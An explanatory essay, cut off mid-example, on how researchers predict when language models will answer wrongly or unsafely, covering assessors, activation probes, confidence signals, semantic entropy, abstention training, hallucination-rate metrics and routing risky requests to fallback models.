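The assessor does not need to know the answers to the questions. If a model has failed on nearly every multiplication of two eight-digit numbers in the test set, a very simple classifier can predict that the model will fail on the next one.

*Reject Before You Run* (Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2022) represents each test result as a triple $\langle \pi, \mu, r \rangle$, where $\pi$ describes the answering model, $\mu$ describes the input, and $r$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The assessor estimates the probability of success, $p(r = 1 \mid \pi, \mu)$. Because $\pi$ is one of its inputs, a single assessor can cover several models, for example by using each model's size as a feature. Many assessors cover only one model and leave $\pi$ out.

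Checking an input before the model answers saves computation and prevents persuasive wrong answers from misleading the assessor. This protection matters because training on human ratings can make a model's answers more persuasive, as Pacchiardi and colleagues note.

Without access to the answer, an assessor is also limited in how well it can predict failure. Many language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. If a model answers a question correctly on six attempts out of ten, the best possible prediction is a 60% chance of success, and an assessor given only the question can't tell which attempts will fail.

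### An early test on GPT-3

Zhou and colleagues tested the idea on data wrangling, which means converting messy entries into a standard format. A typical task is to rewrite dates in a single style. Each prompt contained zero to ten solved examples, followed by the entry to convert. The answering models were four sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and 22 Google models.

The assessor was a random forest, which combined the predictions of 100 decision trees. Its features were the size of the model and 54 yes-or-no properties of each piece of text in the prompt, such as whether it contained digits or started with one. A prediction took roughly 1,450 simple comparisons, which is negligible compared with running a model with billions of parameters.

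Researchers measure how well an assessor ranks inputs by the AUROC, the chance that the assessor gives a random success a higher score than a random failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On the GPT-3 results, the random forest reached 0.916, close to the 0.929 of GPT-3's own confidence, which is available only after the model has run. The mix of prompts probably made the task easier. The largest GPT-3 model was right 56% of the time with one solved example in the prompt and almost 90% with ten, so an assessor could rank many inputs correctly from the number of examples alone.

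Zhou and colleagues then rejected every input with a predicted chance of success below 1%:

| | GPT-3 wrong | GPT-3 right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 5,114 | 226 | 5,340 |
| Accepted | 6,004 | 13,481 | 19,485 |
| Total | 11,118 | 13,707 | 24,825 |

The rule caught 46% of all failures and lost fewer than 2% of the correct answers. It also saved about a fifth of the computation, which was its purpose. The paper's text gives 24,604 cases, 221 fewer than the cases in its table add up to, but the difference is too small to change the conclusions.

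The predictor would have been a poor safety layer, since about 31% of the answers it accepted were still wrong, compared with 45% when GPT-3 answered everything. Much of this is due to the 1% threshold. Under Chow's rule, that threshold is right only if a rejection is 99% as bad as an error, but a safety layer usually exists because errors are far worse than rejections.

The predicted probabilities of success for the rejected inputs were also too low. If each of these inputs had less than a 1% chance of success, GPT-3 should have got at most about 53 right. It got 226 right, or 4.2%. A designer who wants to use an assessor's score as a probability therefore has to check it against fresh results first.

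### A wider test: PredictaBoard

Data wrangling is a narrow task with visible patterns. PredictaBoard, a benchmark Pacchiardi and colleagues released in 2025, tests assessors on much more varied questions. It contains the results of 41 language models on MMLU-Pro, a set of 11,383 multiple-choice questions from many academic and professional subjects. PredictaBoard trains assessors on one part of MMLU-Pro and tests them on another. It then tests them, without further training, on the 5,761 questions of BIG-Bench Hard, which differ in kind from the training questions.

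Pacchiardi and colleagues tried four ways of turning a question into numbers, from counts of short word sequences to OpenAI's embeddings, and three simple classifiers. Combining these gave 12 assessors for each of the 41 models, or 492 assessor-model pairs. The shifted test covers only 38 models because BIG-Bench Hard results were missing for the three versions of GPT-4o.

Each pair is scored with an accuracy-rejection curve, which plots accuracy on the accepted inputs against the share of inputs rejected. This is the risk-coverage curve with accuracy in place of risk and rejection in place of coverage. A designer with a fixed error tolerance can read off the predictably valid region, which is the highest coverage that keeps accuracy at the required level.

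Most of the 492 pairs did little better than guessing, and some did worse. The best had an AUROC near 0.7. At a required accuracy of 80%, the leading pairs could accept a good share of the questions, which is unsurprising because the best model got 75% right without any rejections. That share fell sharply at 90%, and above 95% it was close to zero for every assessor. The ranking of the pairs also changed with the required accuracy, so the best pair for a lenient application may be a bad choice for a strict one.

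Results were worse on BIG-Bench Hard, especially the agreement between predicted and actual success rates. The pairs that did best on the familiar test, MMLU-Pro, did not do best here, so a designer could not have picked the best pairs from MMLU-Pro results alone.

#### Why the region shrinks so fast

Suppose a model gets 75% of questions right, and the assessor's scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. The further apart the curves are, the higher the AUROC. The table shows how the calculated share of questions that the system can accept depends on the AUROC.

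| Required accuracy | AUROC of 0.7 | AUROC of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82% | 93% |
| 90% | 24% | 75% |
| 95% | 3% | 58% |
| 99% | almost none | 22% |

Real scores do not follow bell curves exactly, but the pattern matches the benchmark. An AUROC of 0.7 is useful for reducing an error rate from 25% to 20% but nearly useless for reducing it to 5%. Even an AUROC of 0.9, which few assessors reach on varied questions, would leave more than three quarters of the questions unanswered if the error rate could not exceed 1%.

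#### Is the assessor or the model to blame?

Pacchiardi and colleagues looked at the assessor's worst predictions for the pair with the largest valid region at 80% accuracy, which used a version of GPT-4o. Among the questions GPT-4o got wrong, those the assessor had been most confident it would get right were short, and many seemed straightforward. The questions GPT-4o got right despite the assessor's lowest confidence were very long, and many were about law or engineering. For instance, the assessor gave GPT-4o a 35% chance of correctly answering a long question about a shop owner who took cash across the Canadian border without reporting it, and GPT-4o answered correctly.

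Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that the assessor's estimates were reasonable and that GPT-4o itself was erratic. Ten examples are weak evidence for that, and better features might reveal patterns that these assessors missed. But if the conclusion is right, some of the improvement has to come from training models to fail more predictably.

### Rating what a question demands

An embedding mainly represents what a question is about. An assessor that uses embeddings may learn that a model is weak at chemistry, but that is little help in predicting whether the model will fail a question about contract law. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., *Nature*, 2026) replaces embeddings with ratings of what each question requires.

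GPT-4o rates every question on 18 scales that run from 0 to 5 and above. They include logical reasoning, knowledge of formal sciences, and the ability to recognise what one does not know. A 19th feature measures how hard it is to guess the answer. Level 3 means that a sample of 1,000 people should have a better than 95% chance of including someone who gets the answer right, and each further level multiplies the sample size by ten.

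The ratings describe the question, not the model, so the same ratings can be used for every model. Zhou and colleagues rated more than 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks, ran 15 models on them, and trained a random forest for each model to predict its success from the ratings. A smaller version trained on the six most informative features usually scored only 0.01 to 0.03 lower. The table gives the AUROC of this smaller version for four of the models, all now several generations old.

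| Answering model | Questions right | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41% | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| o1-mini | 77% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| o1 | 84% | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

These assessors keep most of their skill on unfamiliar material, which is their main advance over earlier ones. They lose more skill when predicting o1 and o1-mini, which reason at length before answering, than when predicting GPT-4o, which does not.

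The scores look much better than PredictaBoard's 0.7, but they come from an easier prediction task. The 20 benchmarks mix very easy questions with very hard ones, which are easier to tell apart than questions of similar difficulty. Part of the predictive skill also comes from the format of the tests. An assessor given only ratings of how unusual a question was, how long it would take and how easy it was to guess still predicted fairly well. Customers' requests to a chatbot rarely include multiple-choice options, so ratings of guessability would help less there.

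Calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual success rates, was nearly perfect on familiar tasks. With the smaller assessor, the average gap between the two rates for GPT-4o rose from about 1 percentage point to about 6 on new benchmarks. That gap may be acceptable for choosing the cheaper of two models, but it exceeds the entire error allowance of a system that may give at most 5% wrong answers.

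Zhou and colleagues list several causes of the remaining unpredictability. Some right answers are lucky guesses, and others come from questions the model memorised in training. Two phrasings of one question can produce different answers despite identical ratings. The automatic graders and raters also make mistakes, so even a perfect assessor would appear to make errors. In a live system, the ratings also add computation, because a rating model has to process every request.

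### Reading the model before it answers

The predictor can take its features from the answering model. As a language model reads a question, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from these numbers, such as whether the coming answer will be right. The model only has to read the question for the probe to work, so a rejection still saves most of the computation a long answer would take. The designer needs access to the model's internals, which most outside users of a commercial model don't have.

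Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, use one of the simplest possible probes. They record the activations $h$ at the last word of each question and average them separately for the questions that the model got right and those it got wrong. If $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the two averages and $m$ is the point halfway between them, the score of a new question is

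$$\frac{(h - m) \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}, \qquad w = m_1 - m_0.$$

A high score means that the model's activations lie towards those for questions it got right. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained this probe on general trivia questions for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They compared it with an assessor that used an embedding of the question's text. The table shows each method's average AUROC across the six models.

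| Test questions | Text assessor | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (same kind as in training) | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Countries of cities | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| School maths word problems | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The text assessor was slightly better than the probe on trivia and much worse on most other questions, including simple arithmetic, where it did worse than guessing. It had probably learned which trivia topics each model was good at. The activations seem to contain more general information about whether the model knows an answer. In line with this, when a model responded "I don't know", its probe score was usually near the bottom of the range.

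On word problems that need several steps, neither method was much better than guessing, and adding more trivia questions to the training set did not help. Probes did reasonably well when they were trained and tested on the same kind of question, so the difficulty is in transferring from factual questions to multi-step reasoning. Probes need little data. On factual questions, about 160 graded examples gave solid results, and 2,560 worked as well as nearly 50,000. An operator can therefore collect a few thousand graded examples from its own service instead of relying on a general trivia set.

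#### Longer reasoning makes prediction harder

Probes trained directly on mathematics and code can work well, at least for smaller models. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 for predicting whether a model's first attempt at a program would pass its tests. Longer prompts tend to describe different kinds of tasks, so a probe might succeed just by measuring prompt length. The paper therefore removes the linear effect of length from the activations, and reports that length alone gives an AUROC of only 0.657.

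In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning. When they raised the reasoning setting from low to high, the model's accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the AUROC of a linear probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64. On code, probes reached an AUROC of about 0.9 for two small models that solved around 15% of the problems, but only about 0.7 for GPT-OSS-20B, which solved nearly 80%.

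One plausible reason is that a model's success increasingly depends on the reasoning it does after the probe has made its prediction. A more flexible probe recovered part of the loss on mathematics and reached 0.76 at the high setting, so some of the information was still there in a form that a linear probe could not use. In another test, the flexible probe was worse than the linear one at predicting how often the model would succeed over several attempts. The loss is a serious limit for a safety layer because the strongest current models usually reason before they answer.

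Difficulty for people is also a poor substitute for difficulty for the model. Lugoloobi and colleagues used about 4,000 competition problems with difficulty scores based on secondary school students' results. Probes predicted these human scores from the model's activations much more accurately than they predicted the model's own success rate. But a probe for the model's own success predicted its failures better than a probe for human difficulty did, and the gap between human and model difficulty widened with more reasoning. The model also wrote longer solutions to problems that students found hard, even when it solved them reliably. A rule that rejects an answer because the problem looks hard to people, or because the model writes a long solution, would therefore reject many good answers.

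Even an imperfect probe can save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues used probes to choose among several models and settings for each problem. On MATH, a standard mathematics benchmark, this matched the accuracy of the strongest option at about 70% lower cost. A wrong choice of model or setting loses a little accuracy or wastes a few cents, so the probe can be wrong much more often than one that guards against serious errors.

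### Can assessors predict unsafe answers?

An evaluator could also train an assessor to predict harmful responses rather than wrong answers, by labeling each response in the training data as harmful or harmless. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose this extension for PredictaBoard but test only correctness. The supplement to the *Nature* paper likewise leaves ratings of "safety" demands to future work.

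The existing ratings may not be enough to predict unsafe answers, because they describe what a solver needs in order to answer correctly. A model may be able to write a threatening letter and still decline to do so, so an assessor also has to predict the model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do. A co-author of the *Nature* paper, in the post *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, describes scales for propensities as a promising future extension. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) studies how to measure propensities and uses the existing demand ratings as features for assessors that predict risk before the model answers.

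Much of the work on safety prediction so far has focused on detecting harmful prompts. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained small probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to recognise such prompts. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful prompts found with the share of flags that are correct, of 99% on one dataset and 83% and 84% on two others. Khatri and colleagues describe this as competitive with safety models more than a thousand times larger.

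A harmful prompt often gets a harmless response. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, compared human ratings of prompts and responses for sexual content, self-harm, hate and violence. The response was less severe than the prompt in 61% of cases, equally severe in 36%, and worse in 3%. In some of the worse cases, the prompt was benign and the model added harmful detail that nobody had asked for. A filter that checks only for harmful prompts would let these benign prompts through. It would also block some prompts that the model would have handled well, such as a message about self-harm that would have received a supportive reply.

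*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) finds a similar gap. Labels for the prompt matched labels for the whole exchange in only 57% to 63% of 1,050 audited cases, depending on who did the labelling. Whether a prompt led to a harmful response also depended on the model, and larger models were not consistently safer. A label on the prompt therefore cannot predict which model will fail, but an assessor trained on one model's own responses is at least trained to predict that model's failures.

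Such an assessor would have few failures to learn from. Of the 41,944 prompt-response pairs in that study, 1,535 (3.7%) were harmful. A language model produced most of the labels, because having people label so many responses would have cost too much. The human annotators disagreed with each other more than the language model disagreed with one of them, so what counts as a failure is less certain here than for a maths problem.

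When failures are rare, false positives can also outnumber correct rejections. Suppose an assessor caught 90% of the harmful responses in this set and wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless ones. It would flag about 1,380 harmful responses and 4,040 harmless ones, so about three out of four rejections would be mistakes. That could be acceptable if rejected requests went to another model that could still help the user, but hard to justify if every rejection ended in a refusal.

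## How well do models know when they are likely to be wrong?

An assessor predicts from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. Once the model has answered, a rejector can also use the probabilities the model gave to the words in its answer, the confidence it states when asked, and how closely repeated answers agree. These confidence signals help identify wrong answers, but a model can still give the same wrong answer repeatedly with high confidence.

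### Confidence signals in the answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token before choosing one. A simple confidence score averages the logarithms of the chosen tokens' probabilities. Another takes the lowest probability in the answer, because one doubtful name or number can make the whole answer wrong. Both scores require almost no extra computation, since the model calculates these probabilities anyway, but some commercial services do not reveal them. The scores also depend on wording. If a model splits its probability evenly between "George Eliot" and "Mary Ann Evans", two names for the same novelist, each name gets only about half, even though nearly all the probability is on the same person.

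An operator can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works with any model and adds only a few tokens, but the stated confidence is often too high. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied a small open model after reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a reward. When only correct answers earned a reward, the model's stated confidence averaged 100% on questions it got right and 98% on questions it got wrong.

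A related method, P(True), shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is true. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, take the model's raw scores for the tokens "True" and "False", $\ell_T$ and $\ell_F$, and compute

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell_T - \ell_F)}}.$$

A difference of 2 between the token scores gives a confidence of 88%. The model's output never includes this number, so the operator needs access to the scores.

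Checking for agreement requires no such access. The operator asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and measures how often the answers match. The model therefore has to generate several full answers instead of one.

#### Semantic entropy on one question

Simple matching fails when the same answer can take many forms. Semantic entropy solves this by grouping answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. Suppose an operator asks a model ten times who wrote *Middlemarch* and gets these replies:

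| Reply | Times | Person meant |
|---|---|---|
| George Eliot | 4 | George Eliot |
| Mary Ann Evans | 2 | George Eliot |
| The author is George Eliot | 1 | George Eliot |
| Jane Austen | 2 | Jane Austen |
| Charlotte Brontë | 1 | Charlotte Brontë |

Another language model usually does the grouping, by checking whether each reply implies the other. Here the three groups contain 70%, 20% and 10% of the replies. If $p_k$ is the share of group $k$, the entropy is

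$$-\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k = 0.360 + 0.464 + 0.332 \approx 1.16 \text{ bits}.$$

For ten replies, entropy ranges from 0 bits if they all have the same meaning to 3.32 bits if they all have different meanings. Counting each of the five wordings as a separate answer would have given 2.12 bits, making the model look much less sure than it is. A system that rejects questions above 1 bit would still reject this one, although the most common answer is right.

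If the model had replied "Charlotte Brontë" all ten times, the entropy would have been zero. Terven and colleagues note that semantic entropy is designed to detect arbitrary errors, which vary from one attempt to the next, and that any method based on agreement can miss consistent errors.

| Signal | Access needed | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | token probabilities | almost none |
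| Stated confidence | text only | a few tokens |
| P(True) | token probabilities | one short check of the answer |
| Agreement among samples | text only | several full answers |
| Semantic entropy | text only | several full answers and comparisons of their meaning |

More computation does not always give a better signal. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) compared signals for deciding whether a small open model should solve a mathematics problem or hand it to a stronger system. Measured by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two decisions, the lowest token probability in a single answer scored 0.76, agreement among five answers 0.78, and semantic entropy over five answers 0.75. On short factual questions, semantic entropy identified wrong answers much better than token probability did, as the comparison with TruthRL showed.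 One plausible reason is that mathematical answers are usually numbers or formulas, so there are fewer wordings to group. An operator can also combine several signals, as some content moderation systems do.

### Calibration and ranking

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 800 right and reports 80% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores can't be used to choose which answers to keep. A threshold of 80% or lower accepts all 200 errors, and a higher one rejects all 800 correct answers. The AUROC of its confidence scores is 0.5, the same as ranking the answers at random.

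Suppose another model is also right 80% of the time, but reports 32% confidence when it is right and 31% when it is wrong. This model is badly calibrated, yet a threshold between the two removes every error and keeps every correct answer. Luo and colleagues conclude that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for selective prediction.

Terven and colleagues separated the two properties in an experiment on Qwen3-14B. They asked the model 2,000 trivia questions and accepted an answer only if its score was above 65%, then repeated the test with a threshold of 85%. The table combines the results for both thresholds.

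| Confidence score | AUROC | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.779 | 71.0% | 35.7% |
| P(True), recalibrated | 0.779 | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| Trained selector, recalibrated | 0.852 | 30.9% | 14.5% |

Recalibration on 500 graded answers lowered the model's inflated scores, so the same thresholds became much stricter. It did not change the ranking of the answers, so errors fell only because the model answered fewer questions. The trained selector, a modified copy of the model, had learned from 8,000 graded answers to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. It accepted more answers than the recalibrated score did and made fewer errors, so it must have ranked the answers better.

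A designer who sets the threshold by Chow's rule still needs the model to be well calibrated on the questions users ask. When Terven and colleagues applied the same selector to a different set of factual questions, it accepted 9.5% of the answers and 43% of those were wrong, far more than either threshold should allow. Strict grading inflated the error rates, since a review of 150 responses found 40 correct ones marked as errors. Even with those corrections, the system scored slightly worse than one that never answered.

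### Rewarding "I don't know"

A model can also learn to abstain, or reply "I don't know", when it would probably be wrong. Refusal training instead teaches a model to decline harmful requests that it could fulfil. Ordinary training discourages abstention. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, points out that grading without a penalty for wrong answers gives models an incentive to attempt every question.

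Let $r_R$, $r_W$ and $r_A$ be the rewards for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. If the model has a chance $p$ of being right, its expected reward for answering is $p\,r_R + (1-p)\,r_W$. Answering therefore pays when

$$p > \frac{r_A - r_W}{r_R - r_W}.$$

Under TruthRL's rewards, answering and abstaining have the same expected reward when the model has a 50% chance of being right. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reward for an error at 0 and varies the reward for abstaining. Terven and colleagues vary the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one.

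| Training scheme | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| TruthRL | 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| Arora and colleagues, most cautious setting | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 80% |
| Terven and colleagues, stricter test threshold | 0.15 | −0.85 | 0 | 85% |

This reward implements Chow's rule. It makes abstaining worthwhile when the chance of success is below a threshold, but the model still has to learn to estimate that chance.

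#### Why the reward alone may not work

Reinforcement learning often samples several responses to a question and rewards each one relative to the group's average. If every response in the group attempts an answer, a harsher scoring rule of the kind Terven and colleagues use lowers all the rewards by the same amount. The differences between responses stay the same, so the model learns nothing new about when to abstain. Terven and colleagues tried four versions of this training, with three runs each, and found no consistent benefit from the changes they tested. The 12 runs took 23.7 hours, compared with 1.9 hours for three runs of the selector.

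A model can also learn to abstain every time. Arora and colleagues trained a small network to cross a maze, with a full reward for reaching the goal and a reward of 0.4 for stopping at an easily reached safe square. Two standard algorithms soon taught it to head for the safe square in every maze. With one of them, a reward of 0.1 instead made the network almost stop using the safe square. This happens because the training signal shrinks towards zero as any one outcome becomes nearly certain, so further training does little to change a network that almost always chooses the safe square.

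To avoid this, Arora and colleagues maximize

$$(1-s)\log P(\text{success}) + s \log\bigl(1 - P(\text{error})\bigr),$$

where $s$ is the reward for the safe option. The logarithm of the chance of success falls without limit as that chance approaches zero. The training therefore keeps pushing a model that has stopped trying to solve problems back towards success.

They used this method to train a language model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics. Each problem came with a sentence that set the level of caution, such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for US school students, moving from the boldest to the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% of problems to 8.9%, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. But even at the boldest setting the model solved at most about a fifth of the problems, so at least a third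 of the answers it gave at the most cautious setting were wrong.

Rewarding caution sometimes improves performance too. In Minesweeper, where revealing a mine ends the game, a reward of 0.5 for surviving without finishing raised the share of completed games from 67.4% to 77.4% and cut the share that ended on a mine from 17.0% to 6.0%. Without that reward, the model made many more errors late in the game, when it had nothing to lose by guessing.

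Training a model to judge whether it can solve a problem can also make it worse at solving problems. Yang and colleagues used ordinary supervised training to teach six models to label each problem as one to solve or one to hand over. On average, the models kept only about a third of their original performance in mathematics and a fifth in science. With reinforcement learning, models kept nearly all of their original performance.

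The supervised models could also hand over roughly the right number of problems but choose the wrong ones. One version, trained with explanations from a stronger model, chose to attempt 82.4% of mathematics problems and could solve 81.8%. Its decisions about whether to attempt a problem were right 79.0% of the time, slightly below the 81.8% it would have achieved by attempting every problem. The version trained by reinforcement learning decided correctly 87.8% of the time.

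### Training the ranking directly

Luo and colleagues reward a model for ranking its answers correctly and use an external threshold to accept or reject them. They aim to lower the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), the average selective risk over all levels of coverage.

During training, the model answers a batch of questions and states its confidence in each answer. The algorithm then sorts the answers by confidence. A right answer earns a reward that grows with its position, and a wrong answer loses the same amount. For the answer in position $r$ out of $N$, counting from the least confident, the amount is

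$$\sum_{j=1}^{r} \frac{1}{N-j+1}.$$

With four answers, the amounts are 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08. An error in the model's most confident answer counts about eight times as much as one in its least confident answer. The real batches contained 1,536 answers.

Luo and colleagues compared this with the original model, one rewarded only for correctness, and one rewarded for both correctness and calibration. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B after training on questions that require combining several facts. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

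| Reward used in training | AURC | Calibration error | Accuracy at 10% coverage | Accuracy at 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.60 | 0.57 | 46.0% | 37.8% |
| Correctness | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% | 41.8% |
| Correctness and calibration | 0.51 | 0.05 | 53.5% | 50.4% |
| Ranking | 0.44 | 0.24 | 66.0% | 57.2% |

The model trained on ranking was much worse calibrated than the one trained on calibration, but better at choosing which answers to keep. It was typically no more accurate than the other models when they all had to answer every question, so most of its advantage came from ranking its answers better. The advantage was smaller after training on mathematics, with an area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) of 0.24 for ranking training and 0.26 for calibration training.

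Results on medical exam questions show how far this is from a usable safety layer. The trained models got 57% to 59% of the questions right, and Luo and colleagues set thresholds meant to raise this to 75%. The model trained on ranking then answered 3.0% of the test questions and got 78.9% of those right (30 of 38). The model trained on calibration answered 1.4% and got 72.2% right (13 of 18). With so few answers, the difference in accuracy between these two models could easily be chance, and both would leave at least 97% of the questions to someone else. No threshold brought the model trained only on correctness up to the target.

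### Does abstention training improve judgment or answers?

A model that learns to abstain may also learn to answer better, and both changes reduce errors. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. An external threshold rejects 30 questions, including 25 that the model would have got wrong, which leaves 15 errors among 70 answers, or 21%. A version of the model trained to abstain also declines 30 questions and avoids 25 errors, but training has corrected four other answers as well, so 11 errors remain, or 16%. Its error rate is lower even though it is no better at recognising its mistakes.

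According to *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, published in October 2026, TruthRL's advantage over semantic entropy came from better answers, which lowered its error rate by about 5 percentage points on average.

This is compatible with the results of Luo and colleagues. TruthRL trains the decision to abstain, whereas they train only the score behind it.

The alternative, training only for accuracy and adding a threshold afterwards, can make confidence scores less reliable. Accuracy training improved the answers of all three models in the October study, but it often made Llama-3.1-8B's token probabilities, P(True) and semantic entropy worse at ranking those answers. A probe held up much better because the researchers retrained it on the updated model. An operator should therefore retest the confidence score after every model update, and retrain it if necessary.

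The results for this alternative also vary by model. Its error rate was about 5 points lower than TruthRL's on Qwen3-8B, which reasons before answering, but 0.3 points higher on average on the two other models. Its small average advantage over TruthRL therefore came entirely from Qwen3-8B.

### Questions that have no answer

Most of these experiments use questions with a known answer. Users also ask questions that nobody could answer as written, such as how long a journey will take, without giving the distance. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets that include such questions. Some of these questions have no known answer, while others lack necessary details, rest on a false premise, invite subjective interpretations or depend on outdated information.

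Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Training models to reason made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which reasoning models are explicitly trained on. A likely reason is that this training usually rewards a model for reaching an answer and never for recognising that there is none.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have some internal understanding of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not. If so, training with a better reward might teach them to abstain. Arora and colleagues tested their mathematics model on AbstentionBench and found that its average F1 score for abstention rose from 0.472 at a bold setting to 0.677 at the most cautious one. A general-purpose model of the same size scored 0.590. The improvement extended to history and medicine, which were not part of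 the model's abstention training.

### How often do current models guess?

The 20 models in the 2025 study are now several generations old. For current models, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures factual recall in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. The firm removed questions that had become too easy when it launched this version in October 2026. It reports a "hallucination rate", which is

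$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions not attempted}}.$$

On questions it does not answer correctly, Gemini 4 Argon at its high effort setting gives a wrong answer 4% of the time and otherwise declines to answer. The rate for Claude Fable 5.2 is roughly 57%, calculated from its other scores. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, more than any other model, and has a net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore gives wrong answers to about 12% of all questions, out of the 21% it does not answer correctly. An operator could use Argon's "I don't know" to trigger a reroute or an escalation, but would need a separate confidence score to catch most of Fable 5.2's errors.

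The formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate is not the share of answers that are wrong. Three invented models, each facing 100 questions, show the difference:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows a lot, often guesses | 80 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 11% |
| Knows little, often guesses | 20 | 40 | 40 | 50% | 67% |
| Knows little, rarely guesses | 20 | 2 | 78 | 2.5% | 9% |

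Fable 5.2 resembles the knowledgeable guesser. Despite its high hallucination rate, only about 13% of the answers it gives are wrong.

A low rate does not require much knowledge either. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, among the lowest Artificial Analysis has measured. Too much caution also lowers the rate, because declining a question counts in the model's favour even when it would have answered correctly. And some wrong answers come from false beliefs that the model would repeat every time, rather than from guessing.

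The net score rewards knowledge, but it lets one right answer cancel one error. Suppose an error does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good. Fable 5.2's results would then be worth 79 − 9 × 12 = −29 points. A model that got 50% right and 2% wrong and declined the rest would be worth 50 − 9 × 2 = 32 points, although its net score would be only 48. An external confidence threshold might reverse that order, but only if Fable 5.2's confidence is higher for its right answers than for its wrong ones. Neither the net score nor the hallucination rate measures this.

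## Does sending a risky request to another model make it safer?

The right fallback model for a rejected request depends on the predicted failure. A request that the first model is likely to get wrong should go to a more reliable model, while a request that is likely to be misuse should go to a less capable one, whose help is less useful to an attacker. Either kind of rerouting can make a system safer, but only if the fallback model does well on the requests it receives, which are rarely typical of requests overall.

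### Routing sensitive conversations to a more careful model

OpenAI reroutes some sensitive ChatGPT messages to a model it expects to handle them better. ChatGPT already had a router that chose between fast chat models and slower reasoning models. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) described a plan to use the router for safety as well. When the system detected signs of acute distress, it would send the conversation to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, regardless of which model the user had selected. OpenAI had trained its reasoning models to think about written safety guidelines before answering. In OpenAI's tests, these models followed the guidelines more consistently than other models and were harder to manipulate.

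OpenAI began testing the system later that month, and users of GPT-4o, an older chat model, reacted strongly. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded in a post that the router handles each message separately and that each switch is temporary (reproduced in Willison, 2025). He said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

Switching models one message at a time is less intrusive, because a user who mentions a bereavement once doesn't lose their chosen model for the rest of the chat. But two models with different tones can then answer in the same conversation, and a user who doesn't ask may not know why the tone changed.

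OpenAI supports the router with tests of the reasoning models, which are weaker evidence than a test of the whole system. To measure the router's effect, an evaluator would need to know how many distressed users it detects, how many ordinary conversations it diverts, and whether the diverted users get better answers than their chosen model would have given. The announcement has no figures for any of these.

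### Two models can fail on the same requests

A fallback model's average error rate can be very misleading, because the rejector sends it hard cases. Suppose a main model gets 1,000 of 10,000 requests wrong, while the fallback would get only 400 of the same 10,000 wrong, or 4%. The rejector picks out 1,000 requests, 600 of which the main model would get wrong. If the fallback's 4% error rate held for these requests, it would make 40 errors.

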